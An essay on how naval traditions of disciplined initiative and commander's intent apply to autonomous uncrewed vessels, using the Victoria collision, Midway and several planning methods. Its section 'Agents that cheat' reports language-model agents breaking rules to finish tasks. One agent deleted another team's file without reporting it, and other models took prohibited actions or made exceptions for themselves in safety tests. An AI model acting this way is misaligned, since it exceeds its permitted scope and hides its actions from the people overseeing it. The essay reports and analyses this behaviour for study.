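
Jervis's chief staff officer, Robert Calder, saw the same manoeuvre and urged him to recall the ship, according to More than Nelson's *Sir Robert Calder*. The official despatch did not single out Nelson. Contemporaries believed that Calder wanted it to play down Nelson's part, because praise might encourage other officers to disobey in battle.

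### Markham obeys

On 22 June 1893 Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon was leading the British Mediterranean Fleet in two columns, one behind his flagship, HMS Victoria, and the other behind Rear-Admiral Albert Markham in HMS Camperdown. The columns were 1,200 yards apart when Tryon ordered them to reverse course by turning towards each other. Two ships could do this safely only if their turning circles together measured less than 1,200 yards across, or 600 each. One of the Victoria's officers thought the manoeuvre needed ten cables, about 2,000 yards.

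Markham saw the danger and hesitated. He drafted a signal asking whether Tryon meant the columns to turn that way, but before he sent it, Tryon signalled to ask what he was waiting for. The Camperdown's navigating lieutenant testified that Markham then said "We have got to do it; Tryon means it" and sent the crew to collision stations. The same officer said that the ship could have turned inside 600 yards by using her engines as well as her rudder, but that this would not have been performing the manoeuvre, according to *The Victoria Court-Martial*, a newspaper report of July 1893. The Camperdown rammed and sank the Victoria. Markham's service record gives the number of dead as 358, and Tryon was among them.

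Others had doubts too. Captain Gerard Noel of HMS Temeraire hoped until the last moment that Markham would disobey, according to the United Press Association's *The Naval Disaster*. The Victoria's captain admitted that he might have reversed one of the ship's propellers without orders, and said he would have done so if Tryon had not been there.

Markham noticed that the order seemed impossible, but then wrongly assumed that Tryon meant to circle round the outside of the Camperdown, which would have made it safe. The Press Association's *The Victoria Court Martial* reports that he defended this reading of the signal as safe and called the other dangerous. Noel testified that Tryon's manoeuvres were often obscure but never dangerous, so a hidden plan probably looked much more likely than a blunder. But avoiding even a small chance of a collision between two battleships was worth the embarrassment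 of asking again.

Markham also had written permission to depart from the order. In standing instructions quoted in The Spectator, Tryon told officers to avoid a collision if obeying an order literally would cause one, "while the object of the order should be attained if possible". The court martial regretted that Markham had not demanded an explanation, but held that blaming him for obeying would be fatal to the interests of the service.

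Tryon had spent years trying to teach his officers initiative. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Shouldn't Forget the "Rules of the Game"* follows the historian Andrew Gordon in blaming a wider culture of instant obedience, which left his officers unable to believe that he could be wrong. Opponents then used the collision to discredit his looser way of handling a fleet, although he was not using it that day. The Marine Corps Association's *Nothing Wrong with Our System* puts more of the blame on Tryon for never building the fellowship with his captains that Nelson had with his. On either account, his officers needed more than a paragraph in a memorandum before they would act on their own initiative.

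The paragraph might be enough for a machine. The collision-avoidance programs on today's USVs would have calculated that the ships were going to hit each other, and awe of an admiral would not have influenced them. They would still have made the turn if their designers had ranked an admiral's order above the collision check.

### Waldron is right and loses everyone

John Waldron's case is less comfortable because he disobeyed over which direction to fly, and he was right about the direction. On the morning of Midway he commanded the Hornet's torpedo squadron of fifteen slow, two-man aircraft. He believed the air group's commander was leading them the wrong way, argued with him by radio, then turned away with his squadron and flew almost straight to the Japanese carriers. Nobody else came with them, so they had no fighters to protect them and no dive-bombers to divide the defences. Japanese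 fighters and guns shot down all fifteen aircraft. One of the thirty men survived, and no torpedo hit.

Waldron's attack seems to have helped as part of a series that kept the Japanese carriers manoeuvring and busy with their own fighters, which made it harder for them to prepare a strike against the Americans. People often say that his squadron's sacrifice also let the dive-bombers through by pulling the Japanese fighters down to sea level, but this is less certain, because the fighters had about an hour between the two attacks to climb again.

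A program with Waldron's information might well have chosen the same course. It should also have considered what he lost by arriving alone, and compared leaving the group with following it or arguing for longer. An order often coordinates several units, so a subordinate who improves on it alone can lose that coordination.

### King's two messages

In January 1941, Admiral Ernest King, who commanded American naval forces in the Atlantic, complained in a message that senior officers were telling subordinates "how" as well as "what" to do. The message, reprinted in *Admiral E.J. King's Philosophy of Command* (King, 1941), called for orders that stated the task, perhaps the time and place, and usually the reason. King blamed seniors who feared criticism, staffs who did their juniors' work, juniors who feared for their promotion, and a general habit of "nursing" and being nursed. He told seniors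 to train themselves to accept workable solutions they would not have chosen.

Three months later he had to write again, because many officers had misunderstood him. Initiative, he explained, did not mean freedom "to depart unnecessarily from standard procedures". An officer had to apply all his training and understanding first, and make his action fit the rest of the fleet's like a link in a chain. The January message is the famous one, and the U.S. Navy's *Naval Command and Control* opens with it, but the April message would be more useful to someone designing a machine because it gives the conditions under which departing from instructions counts as initiative. Those conditions are not in a form that anyone could program, however.

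McGeehan, a US Navy officer, thinks that King's problem is back and that commanders who micromanage people will micromanage machines. He traces this habit partly to communications. In Vietnam, a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling above him in separate helicopters, each asking him what was going on. McGeehan argues that officers who rose through the ranks with constant data links have learned to use them the same way. Detailed control fails when an enemy jams the link, and it removes much of the reason for having an autonomous vessel.

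In his second article, McGeehan proposes that commanders practise on the real algorithms in simulation until they can give a machine a mission and leave it alone. The software would also learn how its commander thinks. He points out that an enemy who captured the vessel would therefore also capture a model of the commander's judgment. That would make capture more harmful, which would count against sending the vessel.

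The analogy between people and machines is plausible, but McGeehan supports it with history, not with observations of officers using autonomous systems. The analogy could also fail, because an admiral who distrusts ambitious young captains might trust a program that has no career to advance. A more basic objection, published by NDU Press (2017), is that mission command starts with a bias towards delegating and never teaches officers how to work out where control should lie, which becomes dangerous once fully autonomous weapons arrive.

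### Goal reasoning

Goal reasoning, also called goal-driven autonomy, is a fairly close counterpart in computer science to the steps of disciplined initiative. An ordinary planning program starts from a description of the situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The listed effects also let it predict the situation after every step, and a goal-reasoning program uses those predictions as expectations.

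While the vessel carries out the plan, the program compares each expectation with what the sensors report. If the difference is larger than some tolerance, it looks for an explanation, meaning a hidden event that would account for what it sees. One way to rank explanations is by Bayes' rule. If e is a possible explanation and o is the observation, then

P(e | o) ∝ P(o | e) × P(e)

The program then generates goals that would make sense if the explanation were true, discards those that break a limit, picks the most valuable of the rest, and plans again. Its ability to change goals distinguishes it from a program that only replans. If a minefield blocks the way to the waiting point, a replanner finds another route there, while a goal reasoner can drop the goal of waiting there if there is no longer any reason for it.

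Suppose a USV has the captain's orders for the evening. It predicts that the tankers will pass within five miles, but their AIS signals show them twelve miles off and heading away. The tankers may have changed route, or an enemy may be broadcasting false positions to draw the escort off. Before the signals arrive, the program assigns a probability of 0.20 to a change of route and 0.05 to a deception. It also estimates that a change of route would produce signals like these 70% of the time, and a deception 40% of the time. Multiplying each probability by the matching percentage gives 0.14 for a change of route and 0.02 for a deception. If these are the only explanations, the probability that the tankers have changed route is 0.14 / 0.16, or about 0.88.

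Suppose that, compared with staying put, following them is worth 10 if they have moved and −20 if the signals are false. The expected value is 0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 20 = 6.25, so the vessel should follow. The designers chose the starting probability of deception long before the vessel sailed. If they had set it at 0.25, the same signals would leave a 42% chance of deception and an expected value of −2.5, so the vessel should wait.

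Much of the early work came from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In 2010 Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha tested a goal-reasoning program called ARTUE in a simulation built to train the Navy's tactical action officers. The scenarios included events that ARTUE's first plan did not allow for. ARTUE did better than simplified versions of itself that could plan but could not explain a surprise and adopt a new goal. The result is encouraging, but the researchers supplied both the surprises and the knowledge the program needed to explain them.

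Around the same time, scientists at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California put a planning program aboard an underwater vehicle and sent it to look for drifting layers of sediment. The vehicle changed its survey as it went, sampling more closely where its sensors suggested a layer. The program ran in real water, where people could not steer the vehicle from moment to moment, but it only changed how the vehicle served a fixed purpose.

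Goal reasoning can fail at each of its steps. The program detects only differences from what it predicted, so a vessel that predicted nothing about the fishing fleet will not flag its absence. It can also choose the wrong explanation because the right one is not on its list. Markham made a similar error, although he had the right explanation available and gave it too little weight.

### Refusing and amending orders

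Captains sometimes need to question an order before carrying it out, and researchers have built robots that do this. In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University described a set of checks for a robot to run on each instruction. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now given its other tasks, whether the speaker has the authority to ask, and whether doing it would break a rule. In a demonstration, a small robot on a table refused to walk forward because its sensors showed no surface ahead, but it walked after the person instructing it promised to catch it.

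The exchange is simple, but the robot named the condition that made the order dangerous, which Markham failed to do. That gave the person a chance to supply the missing fact. At sea, the check on authority would also have to handle false promises sent by an enemy, and a vessel out of radio contact would have nobody to ask.

In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley used mathematical models to compare a robot that obeys every order with one that works out what a person wants from many orders. The second robot can do better if the person sometimes gives mistaken orders. That advantage may disappear or reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. An admiral's concern about a neutral government's reaction would be easy to leave out, because most orders never mention it.

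Language models can reduce the need for some of the hand-written knowledge. A typical design gives the model the order, a written description of the situation and a list of actions the vessel can take, and asks it for a plan. A separate program checks the plan against the chart, the fuel and the rules of engagement, and returns any violations for the model to correct. The model can suggest explanations that nobody listed in advance, which older goal-reasoning programs do poorly. But the checker catches only violations of written limits, so a plan can pass every check and still serve the wrong purpose, and the model can produce a convincing justification for it.

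### Agents that cheat

Some evidence now shows how often language-model agents reach a goal by improper means, but it comes from general-purpose agents doing tasks on computers, not from ship systems. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

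Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent followed two steps of disciplined initiative by understanding the goal and finding an effective way to reach it, but it failed to respect the limits or report what it had done.

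The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found related behaviour in cybersecurity tests. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, and treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model that raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, and another that recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Nelson also made an exception for himself, but he had good reason to expect Jervis to approve, and Jervis did so afterwards.

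It is unclear how far these rates apply to a warship. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. The warning seems reasonable, but a navy would use a narrower set of actions and check them differently. If the best rate applied unchanged and missions were independent, a fleet would have a 55% chance of at least one such incident in a hundred missions. A navy might accept that risk if the incidents were like the deleted file, but not if they involved weapons.

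### The price of freedom

A vessel that is allowed to depart from its plan is harder for others to predict and plan around. Suppose a 25-knot USV has been out of contact for six hours. If it can go anywhere it judges useful, it could be anywhere within 150 nautical miles, an area of about 71,000 square nautical miles. If it is allowed to leave its station only for one of three agreed meeting points, the admiral knows roughly where to look, but she gives up whatever it might have achieved elsewhere.

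Whether software should be free to depart from orders depends on how often orders go wrong. Suppose the assumptions behind an order fail in 10% of missions, the software correctly departs from the order in 80% of those, and each correct departure gains 10 units of benefit. The average gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 per mission. Suppose also that departing from a sound order does 20 units of harm, because other ships were relying on it. If the software departs from a fraction w of sound orders, the average loss is 0.9 × w × 20 = 18w per mission, so the freedom is a net benefit only if w is below about 4.4%. If orders fail in 30% of missions, the limit rises to about 17%. The same software could therefore be useful in a confused battle, where orders fail often, but harmful on a quiet patrol, where they rarely do.

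Making the goal more specific does not necessarily help. A post on the U.S. Naval Institute blog cites research showing that people with specific, difficult targets take bigger risks and are more likely to behave unethically, and it warns against basing machine decisions on goals alone. An agent under pressure to finish a task may treat the limits on its actions as obstacles, much as an officer under pressure to meet an inspection date might.

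From a distance, useful initiative can look the same as pursuit of the wrong goal. Calder saw a ship leaving the line against orders and wanted it back. An admiral who sees a USV leave its station has more explanations to consider, since the software may have made a good decision, misread its sensors or responded to a decoy. The report at the end of the process is therefore more valuable from a machine than it was from Nelson. A useful report would state which assumption failed, what the software infers has happened, what purpose the vessel is now serving and what would make it turn back. The admiral could then correct one mistaken inference without cancelling the whole mission. But sending the report may reveal the vessel's position, so sometimes she will learn of the decision only from its effects.

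### Navies that expect little initiative

All of this assumes that a navy allows its captains initiative. One that allows them very little might lose less by automating, and China's is the usual example. Since about 2015 Chinese military newspapers have criticised officers for the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy their forces or handle the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has collected many such criticisms. At least three of the five abilities are parts of disciplined initiative. Chinese warships also divide authority between a captain and a political commissar, with a Communist Party committee for important decisions, which leaves less room for one person to act on a hunch.

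Chinese strategists have their own reasons to be interested in automation. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, reported in 2017 that some of them expected a "battlefield singularity", when combat would move too fast for human decisions. Software that follows the plan exactly could also look like an improvement to a leadership that doubts its officers' judgment.

The Chinese military publishes these criticisms to improve its officers, so they probably dwell on the worst cases. A foreign reader of King's January message could likewise have concluded that American officers were helpless, but some of the men who won at Midway had served in the fleet he was criticizing.

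A rigid navy would also keep its main weakness. A 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a Russian armoured column in Ukraine that stayed put, waiting for new orders, after a drone strike destroyed its fuel trucks. The drones came back 24 hours later and destroyed the tanks. Software that followed the plan exactly would have waited too. The article argues, as McGeehan does, that leaders who are not used to delegating to people are unlikely to use autonomous systems well. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* raises the possibility that new technology will shift decisions to higher commanders and end mission command even in forces that now practise it.

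A navy of obedient captains probably loses less on the day it replaces them, because the machine has less judgment to reproduce. It also stands to gain less, at least at first, because its admirals have little practice in stating a purpose and letting someone else choose the method. But it still loses the chance that a captain will disobey, which its doctrine doesn't mention. Even in Tryon's fleet, one captain hoped that another would disobey, and a navy can't hope for that from software unless someone has designed the software to do it.

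## Writing a commander's intent so that a machine can follow it

A vessel can depart from its orders sensibly only if it has a usable account of their purpose. Navies already struggle to write such an account for people. In *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, Captain Bill Shafley, then commanding a destroyer squadron, calls the intent in naval orders "infrequently understandable, let alone actionable". He blames a planning process in which the staff fills in headings such as "key tasks" and "acceptable level of risk", and the commander's own picture of the operation never gets written down.

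While his squadron was preparing to deploy, his staff wrote its orders in a standard five-paragraph format and kept refining it, but he still ended up explaining each order to his captains in plain language. He decided that the order was for watchstanders and planners and the intent was for commanders. He now wants commanders to write the intent themselves, and repeats naval scholar Milan Vego's advice to use the first person and keep it short and memorable.

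A related complaint is that the US Navy has no fixed vocabulary of tactical tasks. US Army manuals define verbs such as "block" and "seize", so two battalions given the same verb should do roughly the same thing. A naval order to "shadow" a ship leaves the captain to choose how closely, for how long, and whether it matters if the other ship notices.

A fixed vocabulary would help a machine at least as much as a person, but Shafley's remedy of a short, personal statement might not. Such a statement works because the captain who reads it knows the admiral and can fill in the rest from experience. Software without that experience needs much of the detail that Shafley would cut, although language models can fill in more of it than earlier software could.

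### A patrol order in four parts

Suppose an admiral sends an unarmed USV to follow a foreign convoy for three days and report where it goes. The convoy makes 12 knots and has two warship escorts. The order is "Shadow the convoy, stay undetected, do not provoke." An officer might ask a question or two and then sail. Before software can follow the order, someone has to turn it into goals, constraints, priorities for when these conflict, and conditions for asking permission.

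| Part of the order | One possible version |
|---|---|
| Goals | Find the convoy. Follow it at 12 to 18 miles. Report its position every six hours. Leave for home after 72 hours. |
| Constraints | Keep the radar off. Stay at least 10 miles from any warship and 4 miles from any other vessel outside the convoy. Stay out of territorial waters. Obey the collision regulations. |
| Priorities | Avoid provocation first, then stay undetected, then keep contact with the convoy. |
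| Ask first | Before leaving the convoy for more than an hour. Before any radio message outside the six-hourly reports. |

Whoever filled in the table exercised most of the judgment when they translated the admiral's written instruction, "do not provoke", into a distance of 10 miles.

The conditions for asking permission are circular if they cover unscheduled messages, because the vessel would have to send one to ask. Such conditions are also easy to set badly for people. Shafley's orders listed things he wanted to know at once, and he wore himself out answering late-night phone calls about information that turned out not to matter.

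On the second night, the vessel's camera picks up an unlit fishing boat three miles away. The boat is sinking, and people in the water are calling for help on a weak radio, but nobody is answering. The convoy is 15 miles ahead, and the vessel sent its last report an hour ago.

Nothing in the table covers this. The law of the sea obliges states to require their ships' masters to help people in danger, as far as they can without serious danger to their own ship, and almost any captain would at least look for a way to help. She might relay the distress call, or go alongside so that the survivors had something to hold on to. She could also work out that helping need not ruin the mission. If she stops for two hours, the convoy moves 24 miles ahead. At 25 knots she closes the gap by 13 miles an hour, so she is back in position in about 1 hour 50 minutes.

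How a machine responds depends on the form in which people gave it the order.

### Aegis doctrine statements

The US Navy's longest experience of writing down a captain's decisions for a machine comes from Aegis. The crew enters rules, called doctrine statements, that each set out criteria and how the system should treat any contact that meets them. The criteria are things the system can measure, such as a contact's range, height, speed, course and reply to an IFF query. For instance, a statement might label as hostile any contact that approaches from the enemy coast at over 500 knots and below 500 feet without a friendly reply.

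Further statements determine what happens to a contact with that label, and the crew can choose how much to leave to the system. In Auto SM mode, Aegis prepares the engagement but a person must still fire. In Auto-Special, it fires at any contact that meets the criteria unless someone stops it. The captain can turn statements on when a missile attack seems likely and off when friendly aircraft are due back.

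This method works well when the captain can describe the danger in advance and will have no time to think when it arrives. Anyone can read the rule before the battle and argue about its numbers. But the rule contains only the captain's conclusion, without the reasoning behind it. For example, a rule that relies on a missing friendly reply depends on the unstated assumption that the ship's own IFF is working, which it was not on the Gettysburg.

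A programmer could write the patrol order in the form Aegis uses, although Aegis was not designed for shadowing convoys. Under one rule, the USV would turn away from any vessel outside the convoy that comes within four miles, until the distance is greater. The sinking fishing boat is three miles away, so the USV follows the rule and leaves the people in the water. The programmer wrote the rule with fishermen who might report a strange vessel in mind, and did not include a check for whether the vessel was sinking.

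On a destroyer, somebody in the combat information centre could notice this and override the rule. A doctrine statement gives the machine very little freedom, but it was designed for a ship with a captain aboard who remained completely free to use her own judgment.

### The Mission Execution Ontology

A rule about contacts cannot express a mission with a beginning and an end. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have worked on that problem since the 1990s. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes their current method, the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a formal list of concepts, such as "goal" and "constraint", and the ways they can relate. A program can check it for errors. Raytheon, a missile maker that employs Wu, paid for the study.

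The school's researchers assumed that replacing a submarine's commander would take artificial intelligence, so the software on their first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, applied rules to facts to decide what to do next. It worked at sea, but they later realised that nobody could prove in general that such software would carry out a given mission correctly. For the next vehicle, Aries, they switched to a fixed diagram of steps, which let them show that a mission was correct by checking every possible outcome.

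In the current method, a planner divides the mission into phases. Each phase can end in success, failure or an exception, and the planner must choose what follows each outcome. An exception usually means the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to. The vehicle might then hold its position or await instructions. Brutzman and colleagues added the exception outcome when they began attaching ethical constraints to missions, and found that it made the diagrams simpler.

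The planner then writes the mission in a command language with a fixed vocabulary, similar to the one naval officers are said to lack. Software converts the mission into the ontology and checks it for gaps and contradictions. For example, it checks that every phase can be reached and that the vehicle can carry out every goal and detect when it is about to break a constraint. Finally, the planner runs the mission in simulation, corrects it and repeats the process.

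The patrol order might have four phases: find the convoy, follow it, search for it if contact is lost, and go home. With three outcomes per phase and no loops, there are at most 3⁴ = 81 paths through the mission, and an officer could read them all in an afternoon. One of the school's missions, the recovery of a sailor who fell overboard, has eight phases and so up to 6,561 paths. Many of those paths end early or make no sense, but the maximum triples with each added phase, so the method suits short missions better. Loops such as "search again" also need a limit on attempts or time, or the vessel may search until its fuel runs out.

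The checks could catch some of the mistakes in the patrol order. If the planner had recorded that asking permission requires a radio message, software could have found the problem in the "ask first" conditions before the vessel sailed.

The fishing boat does trigger an exception, because it is inside the four-mile limit. But a planner thinking of ordinary fishing boats would probably have made the next step "open the distance, then resume following", so the USV would leave, as it did under the Aegis-style rule. Waiting for instructions would be no better, because the next scheduled report is five hours away. By then the convoy would have gone another 60 miles, and the USV would have neither followed it nor helped anyone.

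A planner who thought of it could add a constraint against leaving people in danger. Before launch, the software would then check whether the vessel can recognise people in danger and reject the mission if it cannot. This is useful because it exposes a missing ability while there is still time to fix it. The planner would also have to write a phase for the vessel to carry out when the constraint applied.

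Brutzman and colleagues had already designed a very similar phase in their lifeboat-tracking mission, in which an uncrewed vehicle finds a drifting lifeboat, reports it, lets the survivors talk to the ship and stays until relieved. A vessel could have this mission in memory and still sail past the fishing boat, because the shadowing mission has no step that leads to the lifeboat mission.

The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* states as its precept that well-structured orders can give commanders confidence that vehicles will do what they are told and "will not do what they are forbidden to do". The vessel's orders neither required nor forbade helping the fishermen, and the method offers little guidance in such cases. This is partly deliberate. Brutzman and colleagues considered general AI reasoning too unpredictable to control a mission at the highest level,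 at least in 2020, and thought it unrealistic to hold an operator responsible for the results.

In their hardest scenario, an enemy places a transmitter on a hospital ship so that it appears to be a warship preparing to attack. If the uncrewed vehicles have orders to react to such signals at once, they attack the hospital ship. If the orders add an identification phase and require human permission to use lethal force, the vehicles report the threat and look for whoever is responsible. Only the orders differ between the two versions. However, the researchers designed both the trick and the order that defeats it, so the scenario does not show how the method would do against a trick they had not thought of.

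### Advance control directives

Whether a planner thinks of the fishing boat depends on who takes part in the planning and how much time they have. To organise that thinking, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", which a commander would sign to cover the period when nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide.

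Devitt notes that some machines, such as missiles, act too fast for people to reason carefully about the moral questions, while others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. She suggests doing the reasoning beforehand, in simulations that run at a speed suited to people. A three-day patrol of empty sea, simulated at 60 times normal speed, would take 72 minutes. The commander would work through many versions of the patrol with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, and they would agree what the vessel may do in each.

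The directive would describe the vessel and the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It would also cover who is responsible for which functions, safety procedures, what to do with a damaged vessel, and what records to keep. Devitt expects the first directive for a new system to take a lot of work. A navy could then build up a library of directives and revise it.

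She also asks whether an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens should reveal its position to help them, which is almost exactly the question the patrol vessel faces. She does not answer it, because she is proposing a place to record the answer. For the patrol, the team might agree that if people are in the water and nobody else has responded, the vessel relays the distress call, but moves away first if an escort is within 12 miles. With that clause, authorized and signed by the admiral, the vessel would do roughly what a decent captain would do.

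If nobody had raised the subject, the directive would help the vessel no more than the other methods do. Devitt acknowledges extensive medical evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and conversations rarely cover what happens. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine will keep to what was agreed. That is a fair reply for a torpedo or a mine-hunting drone, but the situation on the patrol calls for revising what was agreed.

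The analogy is also weakened because a medical directive usually has a human reader at the bedside, a relative or doctor who knew the patient and can say that she never meant it to apply to this situation. Beyond radio range, only the software is available to interpret a control directive.

The method also requires commanders to have time. Devitt's ideal commander is patient, likes detail, and will spend many hours in simulation weighing hypothetical cases, but Shafley, a real commander, could hardly find time to think between briefings. A navy could give the work to officers who do nothing else, but then the directive might reflect their values rather than the admiral's.

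### Meaningful human command

All these methods try to settle the important choices before the vessel sails. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving more of these choices to the machine. The paper takes its title phrase from Devitt but uses it differently. In its version, a person states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, as in mission command among people, and the machine works out how to proceed.

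They illustrate the idea with a fictional story set on land. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy missiles have ruled out a helicopter, and the commander decides to send him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: one fast and exposed, one partly hidden, and one well hidden but steep and slow. The commander chooses the partly hidden route and tells the vehicle aloud to put concealment before speed, to report if its exposure rises above the normal limit, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle then repeats the mission and its main limits back to the commander.

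On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, which takes 2 to 3% more time and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. It infers that the purpose was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

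Hepworth and colleagues treat this as disciplined initiative, and a human driver would surely have done the same. If the journey was to take an hour, the limit was three minutes and the detour took a little over four. But the order didn't specify whether the vehicle had to wait for a reply. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean "ask and wait" or "tell me and carry on". The order also didn't specify whether delays add up. If each delay counts separately, a vehicle could make a series of 4% detours without ever reaching the limit. The story was written to show what a clear order looks like, but its order had gaps, and the vehicle happened to fill them in the way its commander wanted.

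They use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command could apply to machines.

| Can the principle apply to a machine? | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk | Yes | Yes |
| Following the commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Carrying out mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Sharing an understanding of the mission | Partly | Yes, as a working model of it |
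| Showing disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, inside limits set beforehand |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

Mutual trust is the only item still marked "no", because a commander can trust a machine but the machine does not trust the commander. The other upgrades are weaker than they look. The vehicle used to illustrate initiative is fictional, so it is not evidence that a real one could exercise initiative. The paper acknowledges that a real mission would need the intent in a form that a machine can process. It also notes that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, usually with questionnaires, and that nobody has defined what it would mean to measure the machine's side.

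The "yes" for risk acceptance also needs to be split into estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. A machine can estimate that a route carries a 10% chance of detection. In the story, the commander decided whether 10% was acceptable, in response to a query from the vehicle before it left.

The sinking boat is a harder test than the fallen tree. The tree affected journey time and concealment, which the commander had already mentioned and ranked, but the admiral never mentioned anything like the fishermen's lives. A vessel reasoning from her intent would conclude that she wants to know where the convoy goes, that a two-hour stop would do little harm to that aim, and that a radio message might give the vessel away. It could not work out from this how much she values the fishermen's lives.

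If the vessel uses a language model, the model will probably have been trained on text showing that ships help people in distress, and it may well suggest relaying the call. In this case that would be an advantage over every method that depends on a planner foreseeing the situation. But the priority would come from the model's training and not from the admiral, who might not learn of it until the vessel had acted on it.

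### Tasking a group in plain language

In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit sought software that would let a commander direct a group of uncrewed vehicles in plain language. This is appealing because an admiral could say "shadow the convoy, stay undetected, do not provoke" and leave the table to the software. A language model would typically turn the sentence into goals and limits, divide the work among the vessels, and send each one instructions that its planning program can use.

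A group makes the fishing boat easier to deal with. One vessel can stop to help while the others follow the convoy, and the distress call need not come from anywhere near them. But the order becomes more ambiguous, because "stay undetected" could apply to each vessel or to the group. If each of four vessels runs a 5% risk of detection, and the risks are independent, the escorts have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding at least one. An admiral who meant 5% to cover the whole operation would need to hold each vessel to about 1.3%, and she might never learn that her order could be read both ways.

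Devitt gives an early example of how much wording can matter. In 2022 a designer at *Cosmopolitan* magazine used the image generator DALL-E to make a cover showing a female astronaut, and tried hundreds of phrases before finding one that worked, which specified the camera angle, the astronaut's walk and the art style. Models now need much less trial and error, but an admiral whose vessels are out of radio range cannot check the result and reword the order, as the designer could.

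She can do some of this before the vessels leave. The software can read the order back in full, as the vehicle in the story did, and she can correct the 10 miles or the ranking of priorities. This is probably the easiest safeguard these methods offer. The readback shows her how the software interpreted her order, but it won't remind her of fishing boats if it leaves them out. She would learn more by asking what the vessels would do in a dozen awkward situations.

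Another approach is to restrict the language. Hepworth and colleagues describe JSwarm, a small command language for groups of robots, with a structure borrowed from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. A short list of permitted commands makes misunderstanding less likely, but it also makes it harder to say what the mission is for. A navy could let the admiral speak freely and then approve a translation into the restricted language, but she would need to know that language well enough to notice a bad translation.

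### Why the order stays incomplete

Better methods can make an order clearer but still leave it incomplete. McGeehan argues that modern operations are too ambiguous and complex for anyone to write complete and perfect instructions in advance. The patrol order illustrates several reasons for this.

One is that a ranking of priorities doesn't say how much of one thing to give up for another. Suppose the table had included rescue, ranked just below staying undetected. Relaying the distress call would raise the fishermen's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and the vessel's chance of detection by 10. A program that follows the ranking strictly stays silent, however many people are in the water, because any increase in the risk of detection outweighs any number of lives. Few admirals would mean that. If L is the harm of losing the fishermen and D is the harm of detection, a program that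 uses weights sends the message when

0.5 × L > 0.1 × D

That is, it relays the call unless detection is more than five times as bad as the fishermen's deaths. If asked, the admiral could probably say whether she thinks detection is that bad, but the number would be different for twenty fishermen, or if detection might start a war. She is unlikely to have a complete set of such numbers in mind for anyone to write down.

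The order also depends on assumptions that nobody states because everyone shares them. The admiral assumed that the convoy would stay together, so the vessel has no instructions for which half to choose if it splits in two. She also assumed that the two countries would still be at peace on the third day. Such assumptions are difficult to list because people don't think to say them. The admiral would never think to tell an officer to help drowning people, for example.

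Finally, the goals a machine can measure often stand in for something it cannot measure. The admiral wants to know where the cargo goes, but the table lists only the convoy's position. If the crews move the cargo to another ship at night, the vessel can follow the empty convoy for two more days and still achieve every goal. "Stay undetected" has a similar weakness. The vessel cannot observe whether a lookout has seen it, only signs such as an escort turning towards it, and an escort that sees the vessel but chooses not to react gives no sign.

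"Do not provoke" is the worst case, because it depends on what the escort's captain thinks. He may not mind a vessel at nine miles, or he may see any uncrewed craft that has followed him for two days as preparation for an attack, even at 15 miles. The admiral knows something about how that navy has behaved before and what its government said last week, but a 10-mile limit reflects very little of this.

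### People misread intent too

Human subordinates also get intent wrong, so it would be unfair to compare a machine's reading of an order with a perfect one. US Army commanders used to list "key tasks" in their intent, and the lists grew so long that staffs could not tell what the commander cared about. According to Small Wars Journal, many took the list as an instruction to follow a particular plan, which is close to the opposite of what an intent is for. The Army removed key tasks from the intent in 2010 and later brought them back. Vego (NDU Press, 2018) makes a more basic criticism. He thinks the intent should matter far more than the mission statement, and that in American practice it does not.

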